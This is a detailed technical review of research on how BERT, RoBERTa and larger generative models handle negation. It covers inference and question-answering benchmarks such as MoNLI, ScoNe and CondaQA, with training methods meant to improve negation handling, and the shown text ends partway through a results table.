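### Removing and adding a negation

Hartmann and colleagues used minimal pairs, which are a more direct test. In one, the premise is "My grandfather was not a nice man" and the hypothesis calls him the nicest guy you'll ever meet. The correct label is contradiction, but it becomes neutral without "not". They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages, on only English MultiNLI examples. They then removed the negation from the pairs it had labelled correctly and tested it again. The table shows the percentage it still labelled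 correctly when removing the negation changed the correct label, excluding pairs in which another negation remained.

| Change in the correct label | English | Bulgarian | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 71.5 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 71.4 | 41.0 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 54.5 | 50.0 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 42.9 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 26.9 |
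| Entailment to contradiction | 65.0 | 31.8 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 40.3 |

Many correct answers to negated items therefore didn't depend on interpreting the negation correctly. The results for languages other than English also reflect how well the training transferred from English, and the neutral-to-contradiction row includes few pairs.

Tests that add "not" give clearer evidence of the shortcut. On the English pairs from the 2020 project, multilingual BERT was right 84.7 per cent of the time when "not" turned an entailment into a contradiction, but only 33.9 per cent when it turned a contradiction into an entailment. This gap would be expected if the model treated "not" partly as a sign of contradiction. A model that worked out the meaning of both sentences would have no obvious reason to do so much better in one direction.

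### When "not" reverses an entailment

The items on which BERT-base scored 2.2 per cent come from Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), which Geiger and colleagues built to test whether models recognise that negation can reverse the direction of an entailment. A man who owns a dog owns an animal, but a man who owns an animal doesn't necessarily own a dog, because the animal might be a cat. When the sentences are negated, not owning an animal implies not owning a dog, but a man who doesn't own a dog may still own a cat.

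| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Label if "not" is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a dog | The man owns an animal | Entailment | Entailment |
| The man owns an animal | The man owns a dog | Neutral | Neutral |
| The man does not own a dog | The man does not own an animal | Neutral | Entailment |
| The man does not own an animal | The man does not own a dog | Entailment | Neutral |

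Geiger and colleagues took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a broader or narrower term. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails the same sentence with "flowers" in place of "plants". Each replacement gave two items, one for each order of the two sentences, so guessing between the two labels would score 50 per cent. The set has 1,476 items without negation and 1,202 in which "not" applies to the replaced word.

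After training on SNLI, BERT-base scored 94.4 per cent on the affirmative items, so it had clearly learned relations such as dogs being animals. It scored only 2.2 per cent on the negated items, far below chance and close to the zero that a model would get by ignoring "not" completely. The contradiction shortcut doesn't explain this result, because the correct labels here are only entailment and neutral, and both sentences contain "not". SNLI offers little training in how negation reverses the direction of entailment, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. But adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, left the results almost unchanged, perhaps because those examples seldom depend on this kind of reversal.

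### What BERT learned from MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned the SNLI-trained model on some of the negated items. The training items used words such as "person", "tree" and "fruit", and the test items used different words, mainly "dog", "building" and "ball", so BERT could not succeed by memorising the right answer for each pair of words. Its accuracy on the test items rose from 2.2 to 90.0 per cent, while its SNLI score stayed at 90.5. A BERT model fine-tuned on the negated items alone reached 96.7 per cent.

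BERT may have learned the logical operation, in which "not" reverses the relation between a broader and a narrower term, or it may have learned a pattern specific to this test. All the training and test items in this experiment were negated, so a model could succeed by always reversing the relation, without checking for "not". A much simpler model, which adds up word vectors and ignores word order, scored 95.5 per cent after the same training. But its SNLI score fell from 78.9 to 65.9, whereas BERT learned the new items without losing its ability on SNLI. Geiger and colleagues call the test scores weak evidence about what BERT computes.

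They therefore looked inside the model. An algorithm can solve MoNLI in two steps. It first finds out whether the new word is broader or narrower, then reverses the relation if "not" is present. If BERT works this way, some internal vector should hold the result of the first step. Suppose BERT is given "The man does not own an animal" and "The man does not own a dog", and answers "entailment". The researchers replace the vector for "dog" at one layer with the vector from another item in which the word gets broader. If BERT stores the result of the first step in that vector and uses it in the second, its answer should change to "neutral".

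Geiger and colleagues made about seven million such swaps at layer 3, one for every pair of items. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items within which every swap had the predicted effect. If swaps had changed the answers at random, even one such group of more than 20 items would have been extremely unlikely. But the four groups make up only about 9 per cent of MoNLI. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) later reported a much better match from swapping selected parts of vectors. At layer 9, it found agreement of up to 99 per cent with an algorithm that tracks both negation and the relation between the words.

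This is good evidence that BERT learned more than a list of answers. But the algorithm checks only whether "not" is present. That is enough for MoNLI, where "not" always applies to the replaced word, and only once. BERT's agreement with the algorithm therefore can't show whether it would handle a negation elsewhere in the sentence, or two negations that cancel out.

### Scope and double negation

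*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) turns each negated MoNLI item into six, with zero, one or two negations, some of which apply to the replaced word and some of which don't. Two negations that both apply to the word cancel out, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", so the correct rule is to reverse the relation only if exactly one negation applies.

In the table's shortened examples, the hypothesis repeats the premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse". The last three columns give RoBERTa-large's percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on general NLI data, and after further training on either MoNLI or the 2020 project's negated pairs.

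| Shortened premise | Negations that apply | Correct label | General NLI | With MoNLI | With 2020 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | 0 of 0 | Neutral | 96.5 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 0 of 1 | Neutral | 97.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| The cowboy, not very old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 0 of 2 | Neutral | 97.0 | 100 | 93.0 |
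| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 2 of 2 | Neutral | 96.5 | 4.5 | 73.2 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 1 of 1 | Entailment | 3.0 | 100 | 20.5 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | 1 of 2 | Entailment | 5.0 | 100 | 17.5 |

After general NLI training, RoBERTa-large behaved as if the negations were absent. Ignoring negation gives the right answer in four of the six conditions, so a model can score 67 per cent overall while failing completely in the two where negation matters.

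The MoNLI column helps decide between the two readings. Every negation in MoNLI applies to the replaced word, yet RoBERTa-large correctly ignored negations that did not in every item of the second and third rows, so it had not simply learned to reverse the relation whenever "not" appeared. But when two negations applied, it was right in only 4.5 per cent of items, down from 96.5 before the extra training. DeBERTa, a later encoder, scored 8.9 per cent on those items. Both models behaved as if the rule were to reverse the relation when *at least one* negation applies. That rule gives the right answer on every MoNLI item, because none has two negations.

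The encoders learned an operation that carried over to new words and sentence structures, but they did not learn how two negations combine. More varied training helped somewhat. After training on MED, a crowdsourced collection with a wider range of such inferences, RoBERTa-large scored 44.6 per cent and DeBERTa 58.9 per cent on double negation, still close to guessing. The negated pairs from the 2020 project hardly helped with single negations that reverse an entailment, although they were designed to make negation matter. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) likewise describes a wider literature in which NLI models often fail to generalise from one kind of negation contrast to another.

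When She et al. added ScoNe's own training examples, both encoders scored 100 per cent in all six conditions, again on words that did not appear in the training items. Tan and Blanco also fine-tuned encoders directly on ScoNe. RoBERTa-large scored above 99 per cent in five conditions and 97.5 per cent in the other, and BERT-large scored between 93.5 and 98.5 per cent. After training on SNLI alone, both models scored 6.0 per cent on MoNLI's negated items. Encoders can therefore learn the full rule, including double negation, but they needed examples of each kind of case. The 100 per cent scores don't show how the encoders would handle three negations, or "unable" in place of "not", the cue in most of ScoNe's items.

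### Negations inside a phrase

In "They saw not one but three dolphins", the negation applies only to "one", and the sentence entails that they saw dolphins. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, built a test of such cases called NaN-NLI. They took premises mainly from a reference grammar of English and wrote about five hypotheses for each, for a total of 258 pairs. Small changes in wording can change what a sentence entails. "Not even Ed approved of the plan" means that Ed didn't approve, while "Not only Ed approved of the plan" means that he did. "He was here not ten minutes ago" does not entail "He was not here ten minutes ago".

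The hypotheses are worded so much like their premises that similarity hardly helps to identify the label. Entailments and contradictions both averaged 0.96 on an automatic measure of similarity.

Tan and Blanco quote scores for RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI. It had an F1 of 67.0 when it only had to separate entailments from everything else, but it labelled every hypothesis correctly for just 25.0 per cent of the premises. The second score is more informative, because a model that misreads "not one but three" can still label some of the hypotheses correctly. However, there are only about 50 premises, so each one changes that score by about two percentage points. Constructions like "not one but three" are also much rarer than "did not" in the training data, so the low score could reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as trouble with negation.

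### Questions about edited passages

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests negation in longer and more natural text. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and wrote questions about what the negation implies. According to one passage, Disraeli disliked that his family was "of no great distinction", and the question is whether a biography exploring his middle-class upbringing would have flattered him. The dataset has 14,182 questions and over 200 negation cues, 75 of which appear in the test set but not in the training set.

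The workers also wrote three edited versions of each passage, one that reworded the negation, one that changed its scope, and one that removed it. They answered the same questions for each version. For example, a passage might say that a shop was not open on Sundays, and the question might be whether a customer could have bought bread there on a Sunday.

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The shop was not open on Sundays | No |
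| Paraphrase | The shop was closed on Sundays | No |
| Scope edit | The shop was open on Sundays but not on Mondays | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | The shop was open on Sundays | Yes |

A model that answers "no" every time gets half of these right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. Its group consistency is zero, because a group counts as consistent only when all four answers are correct. In CondaQA itself, removing the negation changed the answer for 77.7 per cent of questions, and changing its scope did so for 70.6 per cent. A model that always gives the same answer will therefore fail most groups.

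The table gives Ravichander and colleagues' results as percentages. The encoders and UnifiedQA, a model already trained on 20 question-answering datasets, were all fine-tuned on CondaQA. The last three columns show how often a model answered correctly on both the original and one edited version.

| | Accuracy | All four | With paraphrase | With scope edit | With affirmative edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
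| Most common answer ("no") | 47.8 | 1.4 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| BERT-large | 46.3 | 2.2 | 44.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 13.6 | 51.6 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 73.3 | 42.2 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| People | 91.9 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 |

In Tan and Blanco's run, BERT-large had almost the same accuracy and consistency as in the earlier results. Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy because it requires four correct answers instead of one. But if the model's errors were independent of each other, 46.3 per cent accuracy would give a consistency of about 0.463⁴, or 4.6 per cent, and the actual figure is less than half of that. BERT-large's correct answers were spread across groups that also contained mistakes, as they would be if it often gave the same answer to all four versions. Its results on pairs of versions fit this explanation. It got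 both the original and the paraphrase right in 44.2 per cent of cases, where the answer should stay the same, but got both the original and the version without negation right in only 12.4 per cent.

These figures don't show that negation was BERT-large's main difficulty. Its accuracy was slightly below that of always answering "no", so it may have learned very little about the task. The passages average about 130 words, and many questions require common sense as well as understanding the negation. RoBERTa-large is a better test case because it beat that baseline. Like BERT-large, it did about twice as well with the paraphrase as with either of the other edits. In Tan and Blanco's experiments, extra pretraining on negation raised RoBERTa-large's consistency to 33.4 per cent.

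Tan and Blanco fine-tuned BERT-large on 6,012 ScoNe examples and 5,832 CondaQA examples. It scored at least 93.5 per cent in every ScoNe condition, but no better on CondaQA than a model that always answers "no". The difference isn't due to the amount of training data. ScoNe repeats six arrangements of negation with different nouns, so an encoder can learn a rule that covers all of its test items. CondaQA has many more negation cues and ways of changing scope, and such a rule would seldom be enough to answer its questions.

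Even the much stronger UnifiedQA often erred when a change in the scope of the negation changed the correct answer. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right 91.0 per cent of the time after a scope edit that left the answer the same, but 63.2 per cent of the time after one that changed it. When removing the negation changed the correct answer, the model changed its prediction only 43.5 per cent of the time, though Ravichander and colleagues take this as evidence that models are sensitive to negation to some extent.

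## Why pretraining teaches negation poorly, and what further training changes

BERT and RoBERTa can learn rules about "not" from a few thousand labelled examples, so their architecture doesn't prevent it. But pretraining on billions of words still leaves them unreliable at handling negation. Researchers have blamed the scarcity of negated sentences, the way word prediction rewards familiar pairs of words, and how little a negated sentence reveals about what is true. Several groups have tried to fix this with further training, but it has helped less than some of the headline figures suggest.

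### How common negated sentences are

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic detector of negation cues over several large collections of English text.

| Text | Sentences with a negation (%) |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.7 |
| Book reviews | 22.6 |
| Oral conversations | 27.4 |
| Books | 28.5 |
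| Film reviews | 29.0 |
| Written conversations | 29.9 |

*Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) found a similar rate of negation, 26 per cent, in about 90,000 customer-service tweets. Affirmative sentences therefore outnumber negated ones by roughly two to one in written conversations and by more than ten to one in Wikipedia. Most of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia, the genre with the fewest negations.

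BERT still had many chances to learn the word "not". Rezaei and Blanco extracted about 3.2 million negated sentences from a later copy of Wikipedia, even though they accepted only sentences in which "not", "n't" or "never" negated the main verb. RoBERTa, which trained on ten times as much text as BERT, also gives many of the same answers with and without "not".

Sentences that state specific negative facts, such as "lions don't live in the ocean", are much rarer than the word "not". *Say What You Mean!* (2023), the source of that example, found that large language models often failed to write valid sentences about such facts, yet could answer yes-or-no questions about them correctly. It attributes this conflict to statistical shortcuts and the rarity of such sentences in training text.

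### What word prediction rewards

The training objective makes the rarity of negation matter more. For each hidden word, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the original word. Suppose the training text has 1,000 sentences about what a robin is or is not, and only 10 are negated. The hidden word is "bird" in 90 per cent of the affirmative sentences and 10 per cent of the negated ones. For simplicity, assume the model chooses only between "bird" and "something else".

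A model that uses "not" perfectly has an average loss of 0.325. A model that ignores "not" does best by always giving "bird" a probability of 89.2 per cent, and its average loss is 0.342, only 5 per cent higher. If half the sentences were negated, ignoring "not" would more than double the loss, to 0.693. Training therefore does little to teach a model to use "not" when few sentences are negated.

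Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT mostly predicts words that co-occur with the subject. For "Quran is a ___ text", BERT-large gave "religious" a probability of about 37 per cent. With "not" added, the figure was still 33 per cent.

A negated sentence also teaches a model less than an affirmative one, because it rarely states what is true instead. A model can learn who owns Lexus from "Lexus is owned by Toyota", but not from "Lexus is not owned by Fiat".

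### A language with as many negations as affirmations

If models learned negation poorly only because it is rare, training on balanced text should solve the problem. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training BERT-base from scratch on a tiny artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. The adjectives formed 10 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". The subjects formed 10 groups of 20, and every member of a group had the same properties. If a group's members were good, both "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad" were true of each of them.

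The training text contained equal numbers of true affirmative and true negated sentences. For 70 per cent of the subjects, it included every sentence of both kinds. For each remaining subject, it included only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the missing sentences became the test. For example, BERT might be trained on "*x* is good" and then have to complete "*x* is not ___".

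BERT could have found the answer by learning from other subjects that whatever is good is not bad, or by inferring it from the rest of the group, which was not bad.

| Training | Seen sentences | Unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Further training to label sentences true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These accuracies were the same for affirmative and negated sentences. The accuracy of 0.9 shows that BERT did use "not" in sentences it had memorised, because no adjective can correctly complete both "*x* is" and "*x* is not" for the same subject. But equal frequency was not enough for it to apply what it had learned to new combinations. A missing alternative can't explain this failure either, since in this language "not bad" always means "good".

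Kassner and Schütze report in their appendix that accuracy on the unseen sentences levelled off at around 0.5 rather than 0.2, and the discrepancy is unexplained. A score of 0.5 would suggest that BERT was guessing, because half of the adjectives fit any blank. A score of 0.2 is well below chance, as we would expect if BERT often repeated adjectives it had seen with the same subject. BERT failed to generalise on either figure, but only the lower one supports the co-occurrence explanation.

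The language was also far simpler than English. It had a vocabulary of 349 tokens and only about 4,000 true sentences, assuming half of the adjectives were true of each subject. Of these, 600 were held out for the test. BERT-base has about 110 million weights and went through the training text 2,000 times, so it could easily memorise the sentences. Kassner and Schütze argue that overfitting wasn't the cause, because test accuracy fluctuated around a plateau during training. But real text has many more wordings and contexts from which a model could learn a general rule, and the experiment doesn't show whether a balanced collection of English would work better.

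The perfect score after true-or-false training is encouraging, but that training changed two things at once. BERT no longer had to produce the missing adjective, and it saw false sentences labelled as false. Ordinary text contains no such labels, so a model trained only to predict words never learns directly that "*x* is not good" is wrong.

### Penalising the wrong word

Hosseini and colleagues built that missing information into word prediction. They took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them automatically, and gave BERT-base the original and the negated version together. After "Humans have a rational soul", for example, BERT had to complete "Humans do not have a rational ___". The training penalised it for predicting "soul", using what is called an unlikelihood loss:

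*L* = −log(1 − *p*(wrong word))

If BERT gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.11 at 0.1. In ordinary word prediction, the loss rises as the probability falls, from 0.11 at 0.9 to 2.30 at 0.1.

The first sentence is essential because most Wikipedia sentences don't state well-known facts. Hosseini and colleagues give the example "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River". This sentence might be true on its own, so there is no reason to penalise "improvements". If the text has just said that he did advocate them, "improvements" makes the second sentence contradict the first. When the researchers left out the first sentence, the error rate on negated T-REx queries hardly changed.

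A model could reduce this loss by becoming worse at predicting words in general. To prevent that, the training also penalised BERT for departing from its original predictions on affirmative text. The table shows the percentage of LAMA queries for which BERT and the resulting model, BERTNOT, ranked the recorded true answer first. Lower is better for the negated queries.

| Facts | Negated, BERT | Negated, BERTNOT | Ordinary, BERT | Ordinary, BERTNOT |
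|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| ConceptNet | 2.2 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| T-REx | 21.4 | 11.9 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 3.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

Errors fell by more than 40% in every set, with almost no loss of factual recall. BERT's first choice to complete "iOS is not developed by ___" was "Apple", while BERTNOT's was "Microsoft". For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", the first choice changed from "Paris" to "vain", which is a sensible prediction of what people write.

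The error rate averages 4 per cent, but it is 12 per cent on T-REx, by far the largest set. Some of the improvement on the other sets also had little to do with negation. A control model trained only to preserve its original predictions reduced its error rate on SQuAD from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent, more than half of BERTNOT's gain. The control did not improve on T-REx, so BERTNOT's result there is better evidence that the penalty worked.

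The method did not transfer easily to BERT-large. With the same learning rate, the model's T-REx error rate rose slightly, from 23.0 to 23.5 per cent. With a rate ten times higher, errors fell to 20.9 per cent, but correct answers on ordinary SQuAD queries also fell, from 16.8 to 11.6 per cent. The benefit for inference varied by dataset. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small inference dataset, BERTNOT scored 74.5 per cent on new negated pairs, against 65.5 for BERT. After fine-tuning on the much larger SNLI and MultiNLI, it gained less than two points. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that long fine-tuning erased what the model had learned about negation, but mixing the unlikelihood training into the fine-tuning did not help.

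### Knowing what to avoid and knowing what to say

An unlikelihood loss penalizes one bad answer without indicating a good one. Yoon and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training Gemma 3-12B, a generative model, in several ways on negated factual questions. They counted how often the model stopped giving the answer that was correct before the question was negated. They also checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city for "What is not the capital of Spain?".

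| Training | Answer changed (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100 |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 96.6 | 99.9 |

Unlikelihood training almost eliminated repeated answers, but nearly half of the replacements were of the wrong kind. Ordinary fine-tuning largely taught the model a stock reply for each category. On average, the most common answer in a category made up about 92 per cent of the model's responses. This appears to solve the problem, but it fails when the stock reply is the answer to avoid.

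Yoon and colleagues' own method amplifies the change in scores that "not" already causes. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 7 without the negation, and 8.5 and 8 with it. The scores have moved in the right direction, but "Madrid" is still ahead. Multiplying both changes by 1.8 gives 7.3 and 8.8, so "Paris" now leads by 1.5, half of the original lead of "Madrid". Training then moves the model towards these scores. The required lead grows with the original one, so confident answers get a stronger correction. On five other question sets, the method raised the share of changed answers from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent.

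Another approach is to rewrite a negated sentence as an affirmative interpretation, a paraphrase that states what the sentence implies without using a negation cue. In Tan and Blanco's example, "Extinct volcanoes have not erupted in recent history" becomes "Extinct volcanoes erupted a long time ago". *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations* (2022) builds such paraphrases from short questions and answers. For "Most plastics do not form crystals", the answer to "How many form?" is "Few", so the paraphrase should be "Few plastics form crystals", but the first automatic version was "Plastic forms crystals few". About 9 per cent of the paraphrases had grammatical errors of this kind, though only 3 per cent had the wrong meaning.

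An encoder can then take both the original sentence and its paraphrase as input. In Rezaei and Blanco's comparison, this raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on CondaQA from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. The gain is modest, and the method requires a second system to write the paraphrases and a longer input every time.

### Predicting a negation in the next sentence

Rezaei and Blanco's next-sentence polarity prediction task trains a model to read one sentence and predict whether the next contains a negation. If "The weather report showed sunny skies" is followed by "But it didn't stay that way", the correct answer is yes. The task needs neither manual labels nor paraphrases, because the answers can be extracted automatically from ordinary text.

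They also changed BERT's original task of judging whether one sentence follows another. That task used unrelated sentences as false continuations, so BERT could usually succeed by comparing topics. In the new version, the false continuation is the real one with its negation removed. For example, the real continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank" might be "It didn't display any images", and the false one "It displayed some images". The correct choice now depends on how the negation fits the first sentence.

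After training on 500,000 to a million examples, the models had the following accuracies on CondaQA, in per cent.

| Model | No extra training | Polarity prediction | Reversed continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 |

Reversed continuation worked slightly better throughout, perhaps because it requires the model to process a negation. In polarity prediction, the model never sees the sentence that may contain the negation, so it can learn when writers tend to deny something, but not directly how "not" changes a statement's meaning. The correct answer is also hard to predict. Tan and Blanco trained a simple classifier on a similar task, and it was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

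The gains extended to passages without a negation. With polarity prediction, RoBERTa-base improved from 50.1 to 56.2 per cent on the original passages, and from 44.1 to 59.0 on the versions with the negation removed. Rezaei and Blanco take this as a sign of more general robustness. The model may also have stopped giving the same answer to both versions, which would help most where removing the negation changed the correct answer.

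Both tasks also lowered the error rate on negated LAMA. With reversed continuation, BERT-base's T-REx error rate fell from 22.3 to 2.4 per cent, while its ordinary recall fell by less than a point. When RoBERTa-large trained on both tasks together, its error rate fell to 0.8 per cent. However, its ordinary recall also fell, from 15.5 to 3.7 per cent, and a model that recalls few facts will seldom repeat them after "not".

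### Training on more than "not"

Tan and Blanco used NegCue, a collection of about 1.8 million samples from Wikipedia, to extend polarity prediction to the 214 cues on their list. Half of the samples precede a negated sentence, and the other half precede an affirmative one. Single-word, multi-word and affixal cues each account for a third of the negated half.

They trained a separate copy of each encoder on each kind of cue, then fine-tuned the copies on CondaQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including for a control trained on affirmative sentences with BERT's original next-sentence task.

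| Extra training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 54.1 |
| Affixal cues | 50.1 | 68.0 |
| Single-word cues | 48.3 | 65.2 |
| Multi-word cues | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| All cues | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| Next-sentence control | 46.0 | 63.9 |

RoBERTa-large's score rose by 13.9 points with affixal cues and by 9.8 points with the control, which used no negated sentences. Tan and Blanco write that generic extra training substantially degrades performance, but this is not true of RoBERTa-large on this test. RoBERTa's original training omitted the next-sentence task, so the model may have benefited from practice at relating sentences. Its starting score was also unusually low, almost 11 points below the 64.9 per cent that Rezaei and Blanco measured for the same model without extra training, so differences in fine-tuning could account for much of the apparent gain.

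Tan and Blanco suggest that affixal cues help most because they are more varied and less familiar to the models. But RoBERTa-large improved by 13.5 to 14.8 points on all three types of negation, and BERT-large improved more on single-word negation than on affixal negation. If the encoders had learned what prefixes such as "un-" mean, we might expect the largest gains on questions about affixal negation.

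The advantage of affixal cues also shrank in a fairer comparison that used the six most common cues of each type and the same number of samples for every cue. BERT-large scored 47.9 per cent with affixal cues and 44.3 with single-word cues. RoBERTa-large scored 66.4 and 66.1, a difference of about 20 of the 7,240 test questions. The evidence that affixal cues are the best training material is therefore reasonable for BERT-large but weak for RoBERTa-large.

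### How much of the gap is left

Tan and Blanco also tested the encoders on NevIR's document searches, on NeQA's multiple-choice questions (such as whether crying is not part of "life" or "love"), and on two inference sets, NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI. For the inference sets, they fine-tuned the encoders only on SNLI. "Best" is the highest score among the four NegCue versions.

| Test | BERT-large, before | BERT-large, affixal | BERT-large, best | RoBERTa-large, before | RoBERTa-large, affixal | RoBERTa-large, best |
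|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 70.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
| NevIR | 69.7 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| NMoNLI | 6.0 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| ScoNe-NLI | 62.8 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 61.7 | 64.6 |

The NevIR gains are small but fairly consistent. NeQA has only 100 test questions, and RoBERTa-large's best score on it is about chance. Training on multi-word cues more than tripled RoBERTa-large's NMoNLI score but left it far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and training on all cues lowered it to 4.5. The best ScoNe-NLI score is still below the 67 per cent that a model would get by ignoring negation. Polarity prediction evidently did not teach the encoders how "not" reverses an entailment.

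The extra training may make that rule easier to learn from examples. When Tan and Blanco fine-tuned BERT-large directly on ScoNe-NLI, its lowest score in any condition was 93.5 per cent without the extra training and at least 98.0 per cent with it.

People score 91.9 per cent on CondaQA. Affixal training closed about 7 per cent of the gap between BERT-large and people. For RoBERTa-large, it closed 37 per cent of the gap measured from Tan and Blanco's low baseline, but only about 15 per cent measured from their next-sentence control. Rezaei and Blanco's best version of RoBERTa-large closed about 13 per cent of the gap measured from their own, higher baseline. It answered all four versions of a question correctly in 34.8 per cent of groups, compared with 81.6 per cent for people.

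## Whether larger generative models still fail

Even after extra training on negation, encoders such as RoBERTa still score well below people on CondaQA. Generative models, which write text from left to right, are much larger and learn from far more text, but they have only partly overcome the problem. In tests from autumn 2026, leading models still often gave the same short answer to a question and to its negation, but two of them made no mistakes on a logic test that defined "not" exactly.

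### What researchers found in 2023

Early tests suggested that size alone didn't help. *Language models are not naysayers* gave models negated facts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___" and scored how heavily their top predictions favoured words like "painkiller", which make the sentence false. Among the GPT-Neo models, the smallest, with 125 million weights, did best. GPT-3, with 175 billion, had an error score of 0.172, about twice the 0.083 of a related model with 6 billion. The smaller models may have done better partly because they had learned fewer facts, since a model that doesn't connect ibuprofen with painkillers will seldom complete the sentence with "painkiller".

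Instruction tuning, further training to follow written requests, had mixed effects. InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the negated facts, with an error score of 0.195. It was more accurate than GPT-3 on the SNLI pairs with an added "not" (64.0 per cent against 26.7), but less accurate on MoNLI, where "not" reverses an entailment (47.0 per cent against 54.0). A hint that the question required reasoning about negation lowered its MoNLI accuracy to 40.0 per cent. The paper warns that its main findings may not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT did well on a small sample of the hard examples.

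Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained how a larger model can do worse. In their NeQA test, each negated question has two possible answers, and the right one is the wrong answer to the original question. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the original questions, and takes the negation into account in a share *u* of cases. If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated questions is

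*au* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*)

A small model with *a* = 0.6 and *u* = 0 scores 40 per cent. A medium model with *a* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.1 scores only 26 per cent, because it knows more but still mostly ignores negation. A large model with both at 0.9 scores 82 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the two abilities separately. Question answering improved steadily with model size, while the ability to tell a negated question from the original stayed low and then rose sharply.

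When models had to answer directly, three of the four model families got worse with size. All four got better with size when the prompt included worked examples with written reasoning. That prompt added examples and reasoning together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The experiments also used only 100 questions.

*This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) was the largest test of the period, with 381,300 true or false sentences generated from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two-thirds contain a negation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-65B, which was not instruction-tuned, and Flan-T5, which was. The examples show the usual correct labels, but antonym sentences, about 5 per cent of the set, follow a different pattern.

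| Example | Correct label | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | True | 96.3 | 86.1 |
| Bills are never part of birds | False | 3.1 | 96.1 |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | False | 1.3 | 94.6 |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 99.3 | 6.2 |

LLaMA-65B answered "true" to nearly everything. Flan-T5 judged the affirmative sentences well but answered "false" to nearly every negated one, so its score of 96.1 per cent in the second row is not evidence that it understood "never".

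Fine-tuning raised overall accuracy to about 95 per cent, but, as with encoders, the models learned mainly what the training set covered. Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned on only the affirmative sentences, got about 94 per cent of the negated ones wrong. The sentences are also strange ("Bricks are made of clay in no context"). Two human raters judged 20 and 46 per cent of a sample to be something a speaker might plausibly say. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not let the models reason in writing before answering.

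### Models that respond to "not" but still choose wrongly

Zhou and colleagues examined the internal workings of the six models from their sensitivity test to find out why the models fail. Each model has about 7 billion weights and no instruction tuning. The test has 648 pairs of prompts, made by wording each of 162 questions in four ways. One negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", where "dog" is right and "frog" is wrong. The affirmative version replaces "not" with "indeed".

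In the table, sensitivity again means that "not" moved the model's preference towards the right answer. The last column shows accuracy under negation after the researchers disabled some of the model's attention. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Negated, some attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
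| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
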